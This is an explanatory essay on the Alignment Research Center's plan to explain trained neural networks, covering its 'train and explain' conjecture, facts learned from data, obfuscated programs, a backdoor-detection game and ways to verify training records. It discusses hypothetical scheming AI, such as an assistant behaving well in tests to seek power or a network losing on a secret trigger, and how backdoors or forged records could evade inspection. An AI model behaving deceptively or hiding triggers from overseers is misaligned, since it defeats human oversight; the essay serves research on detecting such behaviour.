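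The conjecture is weaker than a developer would want. ARC hopes that E will take about as long as T, which would double the cost of training, but the notation allows any constant multiple. A multiple of 1,000 would satisfy the conjecture but be unaffordable. The average over seeds also allows occasional failures. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and E produces a useless explanation for one seed in a million. This adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the average squared error, while the permitted error can be as high as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ if G has time for 10,000 runs. The conjecture could therefore still hold, and a developer who happened to use the bad seed would have no warning that the explanation was useless.

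The conjecture is only that a suitable E exists for every T, so E can contain information that nobody knows how to obtain. For example, if T always uses the same ready-made 600-digit N, E could contain the prime factors of N, even though nobody could write such an E. In practice, developers would need a general method for turning their training program into an explaining program, and the conjecture doesn't imply that one exists.

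### A network that won by luck

Someone who watches training can also learn facts that nobody could feasibly confirm from the weights. Suppose T generates a million random networks, measures the average output of each and keeps the one with the highest average. Each network has 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 0 or 1 as if by tossing a coin for each combination of inputs. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so a typical network's average output is within about 0.0005 of one half. The highest of a million such averages should be about 4.9 standard deviations above one half, or 0.5024.

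The winning network has a high average because T tried a million networks and kept the one with the highest average. Nothing about the network's structure explains its high average. E can observe T's selection and record it in a few words. The following table shows what G gains from this explanation if it has time to run the network on 262,144 inputs, a quarter of the total.

| Method | Typical error |
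|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.0010 |
| Mechanistic estimate, without the fact that T selected the network | 0.0018 |
| Mechanistic estimate, with that fact | 0.0002 |

Without this fact, a mechanistic estimator has to use one half as the average of the unchecked outputs, so it misses three-quarters of the excess. Sampling does better because it treats the checked outputs as representative of the unchecked ones. With the fact, the estimator can use 0.5024 as that average and is about four times as accurate as sampling.

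G has to accept this from E without checking it. About one random network in a million would have such a high average without a contest, and nothing in its weights would distinguish it from a contest winner. G could confirm the average by running the network on every input, but that would take four times as long as G has. If an explanation falsely described an ordinary network as the winner, the estimate would be about 0.0018 too high.

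ARC has two reasons for accepting claims that G cannot check. First, a solution to the "train and explain" conjecture comes with a guarantee of accuracy, averaged over training seeds, so G doesn't need to verify each explanation. Second, in cases like this one there may be no better option, because E can only assert that the network was lucky.

We could require explanations that G can check, but G would then need more time. If T could choose among all 2^|θ| settings of the weights, where |θ| is the number of bits in the weights, it could typically push the average output about √(1.4|θ|) standard deviations from its expected value. The squared error of an estimator that ignored this selection would grow roughly in proportion to |θ|. ARC calculates that G would need to run about |θ| times as long to compensate, or about a million times as long for a network with a million bits of weights. ARC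 doesn't expect anyone to be able to run G for that long.

This seems reasonable for developers who run both T and E themselves. But an outside inspector who receives only the weights and an explanation would have to check the explanation by running E again on the original training bits, which would take about as much compute as training. The case also falls outside Christiano's 2022 argument, which assumed that a program can score candidate explanations quickly. No quick score based on the weights could distinguish a true claim of luck from a false one, so E could not find this explanation by searching and has to copy it from the training history.

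### The one trained case ARC has attempted

The Alignment Research Center has tried to carry out its plan for one kind of trained network. The network has n₀ inputs, which follow standard bell curves, and one very wide hidden layer with n₁ units. The weights leading into the hidden layer are random and never change. Gradient descent trains only the weights v₁, v₂, … that lead from the hidden units to the output. The total that reaches the output is

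f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ lists the random weights leading into hidden unit i and σ is the fixed rule that each hidden unit applies. ARC divided the task in two. The first problem is to find an estimator that matches sampling for every possible choice of the trained weights, given a suitable π. The second is to find a program that produces π from the training transcript in time proportional to its length.

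Cumulant propagation doesn't work here, because the trained weights might make complicated relations among many units more important than the simple ones. ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial and describes it by its coefficients. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which for a single input z begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and which are uncorrelated when z follows a bell curve. For example, if f(z) is |z|, the approximation begins

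|z| ≈ 0.798 + 0.399(z² − 1) − 0.0332(z⁴ − 6z² + 3).

The constant term is the mean of |z|. The two polynomials in brackets have variances of 2 and 24, so the variance of |z| is about 0.399² × 2 + 0.0332² × 24 = 0.345. The true value is 0.363, and later terms in the series account for the difference.

With more inputs there are more coefficients. Those of degree d form a d-dimensional grid, or tensor, with n₀ entries along each side. ARC named these tensors after the Hebrew letter shin. A network with 100 inputs has a million coefficients of degree 3 and 100 million of degree 4. If the hidden layer has a billion units, π has room for all these coefficients. ARC solves part of the first problem by supplying the tensors as advice.

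ARC believes that an explaining program can learn the tensors alongside gradient descent, and the algebra shows why this is plausible. If each wᵢ has length 1, the tensor of degree d is

a_d Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ^{⊗d},

where a_d depends only on σ, and wᵢ^{⊗d} contains every product of d entries of wᵢ. The trained weights simply multiply fixed quantities, so every training step adds its own contribution to each tensor and the explaining program can keep a running total. But the same formula also gives the tensors from the finished weights. Watching training might save computation in this case, but it doesn't reveal anything that the finished weights conceal. Success here would therefore be only weak evidence that a training history can explain a network whose weights are hard to read.

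ARC still has to get from the tensors to an estimate of the average output. It needs the cumulants of f to do this, and each cumulant is an infinite sum over the ways of linking copies of the tensors. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up enough terms by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC needs a faster way to calculate the terms and to recognise which ones are negligible. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on this but no complete solution. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would be slower than sampling in practice.

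Even a complete solution would leave out much of what makes trained networks hard to explain. This network's first layer is fixed, so the network can only combine random features of the input and can't learn new ones. ARC lists training both layers, adding more layers and using narrower hidden layers as future extensions.

In its later published work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on untrained networks than on trained ones. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which the base case is a network with random weights. For wide enough networks of this kind, its 2026 method estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each gradient step. ARC has ideas about such a rule but no algorithm, and it expects this step to be much harder than the base case. Two other projects that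 ARC announced in 2026, a set of methods for averages of random products and a public contest, also concern random problems. The small trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* are a separate test, and Christiano said in 2026 that explaining them would be "a huge milestone".

### An explainer that arrives late

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining on a vast amount of text takes most of the computation, and a shorter stage of further training then shapes how the model behaves. A company that wanted to use ARC's method might already have a pretrained model and no plans to train another. ARC's researchers have discussed this possibility, which may make the plan unworkable because the company might have to restart training with an explaining program running from the first step.

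The problem arises because the argument about single steps assumes that a good explanation already exists at step N, and an explaining program that starts after pretraining has no such explanation to update. If the second stage takes 1 per cent of the total computation, an explaining program limited to a similar amount would have to explain everything that the whole of training built into the network. It also could not make up for the missing history by examining the weights more closely. The Alignment Research Center says that arguments from cryptography suggest it would be completely infeasible to extract from the finished weights everything a model has learned.

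If the company had kept its code, data and seed, and its hardware could reproduce the original calculations exactly, it could rerun pretraining with the explaining program attached. This would take at least as much computation as the original run. Using saved checkpoints would need less, but the explaining program would have to reconstruct what happened between them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights without its training record has even less information.

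An explaining program that runs from the start of training could also fall behind the network. If it missed the attention head in *Copying Before Suppression* while the head was forming, it would have no advantage in explaining that head over a program started afterwards. The plan therefore needs either a way to recover from omissions or an explaining program that rarely misses anything important.

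The explaining program would also have to work during pretraining, without knowing which questions people will later ask. ARC therefore currently aims for a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question.

### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls the bet that explanations can be found "much riskier" than the bet that they exist. He hypothesizes that as the phenomena people discover become more complex, the difficulty of explaining them should not grow much faster than the difficulty of discovering them. On this hypothesis, if gradient descent can find a complicated behaviour, it should also be able to find the explanation, provided someone knows how to set up the search.

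His evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. This is some reason for optimism, but it is little evidence about how the effort of explaining a phenomenon compares with the effort of finding it. Chebyshev reported the bias in the primes in 1853, and Rubinstein and Sarnak published a precise account of it in 1994. Noticing that one count is usually ahead of another took far less work than calculating how often and why, although the number of years between the two is a poor measure of effort and the rough reason was available much earlier. If the gap in effort were similar for neural networks, explaining them would be impractical.

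One reader objected that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that it might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". If P = NP, a program could quickly find any short explanation that it could quickly check, including the prime factors of a number N given with no record of how it was produced. ARC's bet is narrower, because the explaining program only has to account for what a particular training program found, and it has access to the training as it happens. Christiano extends the idea to chess programs that people write by hand. He expects that people would have to write those explanations by hand too, and conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

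Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently. ARC expects to use more computation to explain larger networks, but he says that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if the computation it requires grows faster than the computation required for training.

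## Facts learned from data that have no explanation inside the network

Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 will probably continue with "Obama". The weights determine that output, but the reason it is so often correct lies outside the network. A man of that name became president of the United States, and people wrote about him. A full explanation would also include the causes of his election, such as the economy in 2008 and the decisions of the previous administration, and the causes of those, all the way back to the Big Bang.

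A trained network's low loss, the main regularity that ARC wants to explain, likewise depends partly on whatever produced the data. An *empirical regularity* is a pattern like this, which the network learned from data and whose cause is in the world. If an explanation may refer only to the network, the existence claim can't be literally true. The obvious fix is to let the explanation assume some facts about the world and derive the rest, but then someone has to decide which facts to assume.

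### What else might count as a brute fact

Suppose an AI assistant behaves well in every test in which the prompt asks it to. An explaining program could record this as one more pattern from the data, like "Obama" following "Barack", and the test results would need no further explanation. The developers would not learn why the assistant behaves well. It might do so out of a habit that training gave it, or because it seeks power and has worked out that behaving well in tests is a way to get it. ARC wants explanations in order to tell these cases apart. One researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thought this problem was the most likely reason for the plan to fail.

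At that time, ARC hoped to design a score that reflected how important each part of an explanation was, rather than draw a sharp line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A search with a limited computing budget would then find the most valuable parts first. The score would have to give no credit for explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack", but give credit for splitting "the assistant behaves well in tests" into "the assistant seeks power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power", if that was how the assistant worked. Nobody had a concrete proposal for such a score.

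### Apples, the Moon and explaining too much

An explaining program could also waste its computing budget by explaining too much. A network might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts without having a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. But a program rewarded for finding such connections might start reconstructing Newton's physics, which the network never did. The amount of computation used in training would then put no limit on the amount needed for explaining, and the program might use up its budget before it reached anything relevant to deception.

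Explaining only how the network reasons, and not what it has learned about the world, would not solve this problem. The two may be impossible to separate, and developers sometimes need to understand both. If an AI were waiting for a certain signal before turning on its owners, developers would want to know what probability it assigned to that signal. The network's reasoning may also contain many quirks that it can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology.

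ARC's researchers often said that an explanation needs to include only as much as the model knows. This idea is hard to make precise even for a language model, and it means almost nothing for the tiny networks ARC studies, such as one that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

A defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it learns a general rule about fruit. It does memorise Obama's name, although nobody tells it which facts to treat in which way. A score that closely paralleled gradient descent might make the same division. Deceptive behaviour results from reasoning inside the network, so the score would not treat it as a brute fact. However, gradient descent makes useful divisions because they lower the loss, and a sincere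 assistant and a scheming one can have the same loss throughout training. A score based on the same pressure would therefore not reward the explaining program for telling them apart.

ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. If developers had a reliable but very slow program for determining whether an action was catastrophic, they could attach it to the network and try to explain why the combined program almost never reports a catastrophe. They would then need to explain only the parts of the network that affect the result. ARC had no method for tracing the result back to those parts.

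### ARC's revised position

ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a chess network's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns, but by 2026 it had changed its mind. If the queen's value may go unexplained, it is hard to see why an assistant's honesty may not. ARC now holds that everything should be explained in a purely computational system, where known programs run on inputs from a known source. An explanation may take facts as given only if they concern data from an unknown source. *Returning to ARC* lists this separation of "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals.

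ARC also no longer requires the explaining program to select which parts of the network's behaviour are worth explaining, because ARC now wants π to cover all the learned structure. π excludes details without structure, and the estimator captures more of them as its computing budget grows. A quirk in the network's reasoning therefore belongs in π if training built structure that causes it. Otherwise, the estimator handles it by calculation.

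This largely removes the problem of allocating effort within the network, but it makes the plan depend more on the findability claim, because an exhaustive explanation is harder to find than a selective one. ARC admits that the plan has become more ambitious. The plan is also easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure in a purely computational system by calling the unexplained behaviour an empirical regularity.

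ARC's rule is to prefer simple facts about data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network's weights. "This network behaves well whenever someone asks it to" is about as complicated as the network itself, because stating it in full requires describing the network. It could still be true of the data if someone had drawn prompts at random and discarded those on which the network misbehaved. But a learning program that favours simple hypotheses would be unlikely to choose that one. ARC hopes instead to derive the good behaviour from the weights and a huge collection of small facts like the one about Obama.

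This argument also needs a rule that the explaining program must describe the data without referring to the network. Otherwise the program, which has access to the weights, could replace the long description with a single line such as "the prompts are ones on which these weights behave well". Christiano seems to have such a rule in mind in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, where he describes separating the learning of hypotheses about the data from the mechanistic analysis of networks that do well under them. However, ARC also wants those hypotheses to contain roughly the facts that the network has learned, and it has yet to show how to choose them without including the network's behaviour among those facts.

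### A chess network under both views

If a chess network learned only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, no part of its behaviour depends on unknown data. In ARC's illustrative example, losing its queen makes such a network 96.2 per cent less likely to win. If it normally won half its games against a particular opponent program, its winning rate would fall to 1.9 per cent.

Under the earlier view, an explaining program might have just recorded the queen's value as something the network had learned from experience. Under the new view, the estimator has to deduce the 1.9 per cent win rate from the rules and the workings of both programs, and be more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute. With enough compute for 10,000 games, counting the wins would typically be off by 0.14 percentage points.

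Now suppose the network deliberately loses whenever its opponent begins with a certain sequence of moves. Under the earlier view, an explaining program could record "it usually plays well" as a brute fact and miss this. Under the new view, the explanation would have to include whatever in the weights causes the losses. The estimator would then give a lower chance of winning in those games, though Christiano stresses that it would never report that the network "is not trying". The new position answers the objection about brute facts for this network, provided ARC can find the explanation. Christiano expects finding it to be as hard as for a language model, apart from the problem of unknown data.

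That problem appears when the network instead learns to predict people's moves from human games, because its accuracy then depends partly on which openings people like. An opening's popularity is an empirical regularity, like "Obama" following "Barack". The queen's effect on the network's own chances against another program can still be computed.

### A language model and its users

A language model learns from human writing, but some questions about it are purely computational. Christiano's example is how often GPT-5.6, a recent model from OpenAI, solves mathematics problems that a simple program generates at random. The weights are fixed numbers and the source of the problems is known, so in principle an estimator could deduce the answer. In practice, no one can find it without running the model.

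No one can deduce how many real users ask for homework help and how many want relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center defends using samples to do this. He argues that gradient descent has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but that nothing has optimised the world in that way unless someone has tampered with the data. He concludes that developers can safely learn about the world from samples, as long as they understand the network mechanistically.

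Winer's simplest case shows how much this can help. Suppose each input is a single number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and the explanation shows that the network fails whenever its input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135 per cent. If we run the network on 10,000 inputs and count failures, our estimate will typically be off by 0.037 percentage points. If we instead use the same inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculate how much of the curve lies above 3, our estimate will typically be off by only 0.004 points. If the network fails only above 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs, counting will almost certainly find no failures, while the calculation will typically be within about 6 per cent of the true rate.

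The calculation assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve even far beyond the range the developers have seen. With real prompts, a similar assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that a language model does something catastrophic if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the three are independent, they occur together in about one prompt in 125 billion. But if a tenth of the extremely untrue prompts also have the other two properties, the rate is one in 50,000, or 2.5 million times higher. Even then, the sample would probably contain no such prompt.

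Unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue because of how people write, but studying the network more closely can't establish how strong the connection is. ARC holds that the explanation should include the connection if the weights represent it, and otherwise need not contain information the network lacks. This may be enough to catch an AI that is planning to misbehave in a situation it expects to meet. It doesn't help much with accidental failures, because there is no reason for the network to represent how often they occur. To find the true rate of those failures, developers still have to learn about their users in some other way.

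Another suggestion is to replace the users with a second network that turns random numbers into realistic prompts. The source of the prompts is then a known program, so every question about the combined system becomes purely computational. But the second network must have learned from real prompts, so explaining why its output is realistic raises the same problem. After considering this idea, one ARC researcher who had hoped to leave empirical regularities until later conceded that no realistic use of ARC's methods can avoid them.

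Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he thinks the problem has become a series of well-defined technical questions. Christiano leaves real data to a second phase, after ARC has learned to explain purely computational systems. This order makes sense, because the second phase will hardly matter if the first fails. But even if ARC succeeded in explaining a chess network, the original question about "Barack" and "Obama" would remain largely untested.

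### Tools, people and other AIs

Many AI systems run code, search the internet or consult people, so their success depends on things outside the network. In 2025 it was unclear what an explanation of such a system would cover. If it could include only what the network had learned about its tools, it might seem to explain why the network predicts success rather than why the system succeeds.

ARC now says it wants to explain the actual success. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as "typing an expression into the calculator gives the right answer". A separate learning program would find these facts and judge them by how well they predict what happens. The contents of the internet have to be learned this way, but a Python interpreter is a known program, so ARC can treat a network that uses one as a purely computational system.

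ARC acknowledges that the question of where to spend effort comes back here, because someone still has to decide which facts about the environment to learn. ARC wants to learn roughly the facts that the network learned. It argues that the network learned them because they lowered its loss, so a program that learns everything needed to predict the loss will learn at least those facts.

The example of the apples and the Moon shows why "at least" may not be good enough. A preference for simple facts favours one law of gravity over a list of things that fall or orbit, so the program might still try to derive physics that the network never learned. Strictly limiting the program's compute would discourage this, but might also make it stop too early. If the network had learned the law and the program had learned only the two facts about apples and the Moon, an estimator might correctly predict the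 network's answer about a new satellite without predicting that the answer would be right.

People and other AIs are harder to describe than calculators, because a short account of what they do usually refers to their goals. If an AI builds a second AI to do its job, saying that the second does what its builder wants would be another purely teleological explanation. ARC offers no guarantee in this case. It expects the first AI to be unsure whether the second is aligned, just as people are unsure about the first, and it hopes to give people and the first AI the same techniques.

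## Whether the principle separates trained networks from obfuscated ones

Obfuscated programs have explanations too. Somebody wrote a clear program and ran it through an obfuscator, and a record of those two steps explains the result as well as anyone could explain the clear program. The Alignment Research Center's conjecture about circuits also covers scrambled ones. So the claim that an explanation exists doesn't separate trained networks from obfuscated programs. Access to the history might, because people who train a network can watch it develop, while people who receive an obfuscated program usually get only the finished code.

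Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relied on this difference in 2026, when he presented monitoring of training as ARC's way around obfuscation. In the worst case, obfuscation defeats analysis of the finished weights alone. ARC believes such monitoring is necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary. Whether it is sufficient depends on whether the training history contains the secrets that matter.

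### An obfuscated program together with its history

The lock is a program that outputs 0 on every input except one secret string s of 200 bits. Its author chose s, wrote the unobfuscated program and ran the obfuscator on it with some random bits. Anyone with a record of these steps can rerun the obfuscator, check that it produces the same code, and run the lock once on s to confirm that s is the trigger. This record is a tiny explanation, and writing it down takes almost no time compared with obfuscating the program. If we read "training" as "obfuscating", the existence, size and findability claims all hold for the lock.

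| | Does an explanation exist? | Can a program find it with the history? | Can a program find it from the finished code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated lock | Yes | Yes | No, if the obfuscator is secure |
| Trained network | ARC thinks so | ARC hopes so | Sometimes, but ARC expects not in the worst case |

The lock is not a counterexample to the matching sampling principle as ARC states it, because an estimator that always answers 0 meets the error bound without any explanation. But other obfuscated programs do need an explanation. Suppose a program receives a context c and a remainder x of 100 bits, ignores x, and outputs a bit that depends on c and a secret key with no visible pattern. Sampling finds the exact average for a given c after one run. A mechanistic estimator can't generalise from that run, so it needs π to include the fact that x doesn't affect the output.

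The program's author knows this. Someone with only the code could guess it from tests and write the guess into π, but that would just be another form of sampling. They would make the same guess about a program that misbehaves on one secret value of x.

### A network trained to imitate an obfuscated program

Suppose developers run an obfuscated program on ten billion random inputs and train a network to reproduce the outputs, without giving it the code. If the program is the lock, the chance that s is among the inputs is about one in 10⁵⁰, so the network learns to output 0 and does not learn the trigger. If the program does something easy to learn, such as reporting whether most of its first eleven inputs are 1, the network develops its own method, and the training history records how. If the outputs depend on a secret key in no visible pattern, the network does no better than chance on new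 inputs, and there is little to explain apart from the examples it has memorised.

Imitation therefore tends to remove obfuscation, but it is harder to explain why the training succeeded. If the network agrees with the obfuscated program on 99.9 per cent of new inputs, that agreement is a regularity involving both of them. The explaining program can determine that the network takes a majority vote of eleven inputs. But the obfuscated program does the same because of its own history, which is not part of the training run.

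This is awkward for ARC's revised position that only data from an unknown source may go unexplained, because the obfuscated program is known, even though nobody can read it. ARC could relax the rule and learn about such programs from samples, as it proposes to learn about the world. But Winer defended sampling the world on the grounds that nothing has optimised it to fool us, and we can't say that of a deliberately scrambled program.

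### A game of detecting backdoors

A *backdoor* is a change that makes a program behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost exactly as before on everything else. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the finished network will reveal. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore gave the defender an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They defined a game for any class of programs, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

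1. The attacker chooses a program f from the class and a source of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker chooses another program f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives the full code of either f or f*, with equal probability. A random input comes with f, and the trigger comes with f*. The defender has to decide which pair it is.

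The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before learning x*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a program that already made an odd exception for x* and create f* by removing it. The defender would then have no way to tell the original from the altered version.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win if ε is small enough. The defender relearns the program from a modest number of the program's inputs and outputs, predicts the output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the program's actual output. The sample has to be small enough that it rarely includes an input whose output the attacker changed. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the answer more reliable. The chance of error grows in proportion to d × ε, where d is the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which programs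 in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. If d is 1,000, ε has to be well below one in a thousand.

Real defenders have limited computing power, and for them the answer depends on the class.

| Class of programs | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, by relearning the program |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
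| Circuits whose depth is logarithmic in the number of inputs | Unknown |
| All circuits of moderate (polynomial) size | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The negative result for circuits uses both cryptographic assumptions. One-way functions allow programs whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so the defender can't predict what the output on the suspicious input should be. Obfuscation hides the attacker's change to that output. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than random guessing. Neural networks can compute anything that circuits of similar size can, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks either.

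The defence for decision trees differs in using the program's structure. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about individual bits of its input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible end points, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of leading to 30 or more questions. Suppose the attacker may change the output for at most one input in 2⁶⁰, and the original tree f and the altered tree f* disagree on x*. They also disagree on every input that gives the same answers as x* to all the questions the two trees ask about x*. To keep such inputs rare enough, the two trees together must ask at least 60 questions about x*. The original tree almost certainly asks fewer than 30, so the altered one must ask more than 30. The defender can therefore detect the change by counting the questions.

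Christiano and his co-authors call such defences *mechanistic*, and they had few examples. One natural idea for logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defence. It differs from a harmless formula on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. It hides the backdoor only through the arrangement of ordinary gates, without cryptography.

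The negative result assumes that the defender has only the finished code. With the key that the attacker started from, the defender could easily compute the correct output and notice that the program's output differs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly be enough to find the trigger in a trained network, even if the network is obfuscated. They call for versions of the game in which the defender learns how the program was made, but their theorems don't cover that case.

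The game is also only an analogy for a network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, because nobody chooses that network's trigger at random. Relearning such a network would offer little reassurance, since the worry is that ordinary learning produced the bad behaviour.

### Secrets older than the training run

A training history starts with the initial weights and the data, but doesn't include how anyone chose them. If the initial weights already contained an obfuscated part, the explaining program would have no more information about that part than someone who receives finished code.

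Random initial weights would prevent this, but outsiders need a way to know that they really are random. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a method for verifiably committing to a random seed before training. If a public procedure then turns the seed into the initial weights, there is practically no room for a ready-made program. A dishonest trainer might try a million seeds and commit to the most convenient one, but this amounts to choosing only about 20 bits. Finding weights that happened to contain a particular million-bit program would take around 2^1,000,000 attempts.

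This doesn't help if training starts from weights that another company trained. The history then has to include that company's training run as well.

Data has no similar remedy, because useful data can't be random. Someone who chooses a trillion words of text has far more freedom than someone who chooses a seed, but only what gradient descent can absorb reaches the network. If someone labels examples with a secret key and the labels have no visible pattern, the network can only memorise them. If the network learns a usable pattern from the data, the training history shows that pattern entering the weights, whatever the data's author intended. The explaining program fails only when the explanation depends on something the author knew but left out, such as the prime factors of a number in the data.

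### Checking that a training record is genuine

A company that trains its own network can trust its records of the training, but an outside inspector can't, because a forged record could omit the step that added an obfuscated part. Investigating only after training is not a good substitute. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out fundamental limits on inferring from a finished model whether particular data records were used to train it.

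*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines how an inspector could check a training record without seeing trade secrets. During training, the company saves its code and settings, the order of the data, and snapshots of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspector a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the company changed the file. The inspector's checks then run on the files themselves, in a computing cluster that can't communicate with the outside world and keeps no data afterwards.

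The basic check is to restart training from one snapshot and see whether it reaches the next. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would normally replay only some segments. If the company forged one of a run's 1,000 segments, replaying ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors could improve their odds by starting with the segments in which the weights changed most. They also have to allow for small mismatches, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a forger could try to keep the forgery's mismatches within that allowance.

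Choi and colleagues rely on networks temporarily overfitting their recent training data, so an inspector can test whether a snapshot shows signs of recent training on the data the record lists. In their experiments, their procedures caught every attack on such records known at the time.

Cryptographic proofs would be stronger. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince a verifier that they carried out a particular computation, without revealing the private data in it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that systems now exist for proving individual steps of fine-tuning, and that the proofs can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. These figures are for a kind of fine-tuning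 that needs relatively little computation and changes only a small set of added weights. At the same ratio, a three-month training run would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proofs of full training require too much computation for large language models. They mention an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per training step for a fairly small image classifier, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Their method proves only how well the finished network does on a test. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so it can't tailor the network to them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method may well be useful to regulators, but it certifies a test result, and ARC wants explanations because test results are not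 enough.

Xia and colleagues also list less compute-intensive ways to check a computation. Trusted hardware is fast, but the inspector has to trust its manufacturer. Having several providers repeat the computation works if at least one is honest. Replaying from snapshots takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance. For now, an inspector of a large model would have to choose among these.

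Even a perfect proof that the weights came from the declared program, data and initial weights would not rule out a secret hidden in one of them.

### Obfuscated code inside the training program

A training program T may itself contain obfuscated code. Suppose that after every gradient step, T runs an obfuscated program that adjusts the weights a little further. A complete transcript of T would include every operation of that program. But anyone with the code could run it and record the same operations, so the transcript reveals no more about the program than its code does.

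The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" conjecture could still be true in this case, because of the order in which it makes its promises:

∀T ∃E: E explains the networks that T produces.

That is, every T has some E, which can simply contain the clear version of the obfuscated code. Developers need a general method A for constructing E, which is a stronger requirement:

∃A ∀T: A turns the code of T into an E that explains the networks that T produces.

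It is like the difference between saying that every safe has a combination and saying that one locksmith can open every safe.

The stronger statement is too strong if A has to be efficient. Let T ignore its random bits and write out a fixed list of weights. The conjecture then implies only that those weights have an explanation, which E can write out in turn. Anyone can put a finished network into such a T, including an obfuscated one, so an A that worked efficiently on every T could explain any finished network without its training history. ARC expects that to be infeasible in the worst case. It therefore needs A to work on only some training programs, and has yet to specify which. A natural choice would be programs that people wrote and can read, with random initial weights.

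The order of the promises also helps only when the secret is fixed in T's code. Suppose that for each random seed, T draws a new 600-digit number, whose prime factors T never computes, and stores it in the weights. No E could contain the factors of all those numbers, so E would have to find them from the seed, and there is no known way to do that quickly. The conjecture probably holds in this case too, but only because sampling can't detect facts that depend on the factors either.

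Developers don't usually obfuscate their training code, but training programs often rely on other neural networks, for instance to score a model's answers or write training examples. Each of these networks is a program that nobody fully understands, and its training history matters as much as that of the network being trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that using other networks in this way also makes a training run harder to reproduce.

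### What gradient descent can be made to do

Requiring that T use only gradient descent does little by itself to exclude obfuscated training programs, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) show in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn something from examples, a neural network of moderate size can learn it with nearly the same accuracy when trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. But someone has to design the network and its initial weights for this purpose. The designed network works like a computer that runs the other algorithm, and the gradient steps update its memory.

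An obfuscated learning algorithm is still efficient, so a network of this kind could run one. Every change to its weights would be a gradient step, and the training record would pass any inspection. If the findability claim covered all networks and all initial weights, it would have to cover essentially every efficient way of learning from examples.

Ordinary networks start from random weights, and developers usually average each step over many examples. Abbe and Sandon's results on a parity puzzle suggest that these choices greatly affect what gradient descent can learn. Each example in the puzzle has 100 yes-or-no inputs and a label that shows whether an even number of the inputs in a fixed, secret subset are "yes". The subset can be found with standard algebra from a little over 100 examples, and a specially designed network can learn it by gradient descent on single examples. But if every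 step averages over all possible examples and there is a little noise, gradient descent fails whatever the initial weights.

Gradient descent fails because the slope towards the right answer is so small that even tiny amounts of noise obscure it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and each defines a different parity function. If we write outputs as +1 and −1, the squared correlations between any one function and all the parity functions add up to 1. The network's typical correlation with the correct parity function is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, and a slight change to the weights barely changes it. Training on single examples preserves the details of each example, and a network designed to use those details can do so.

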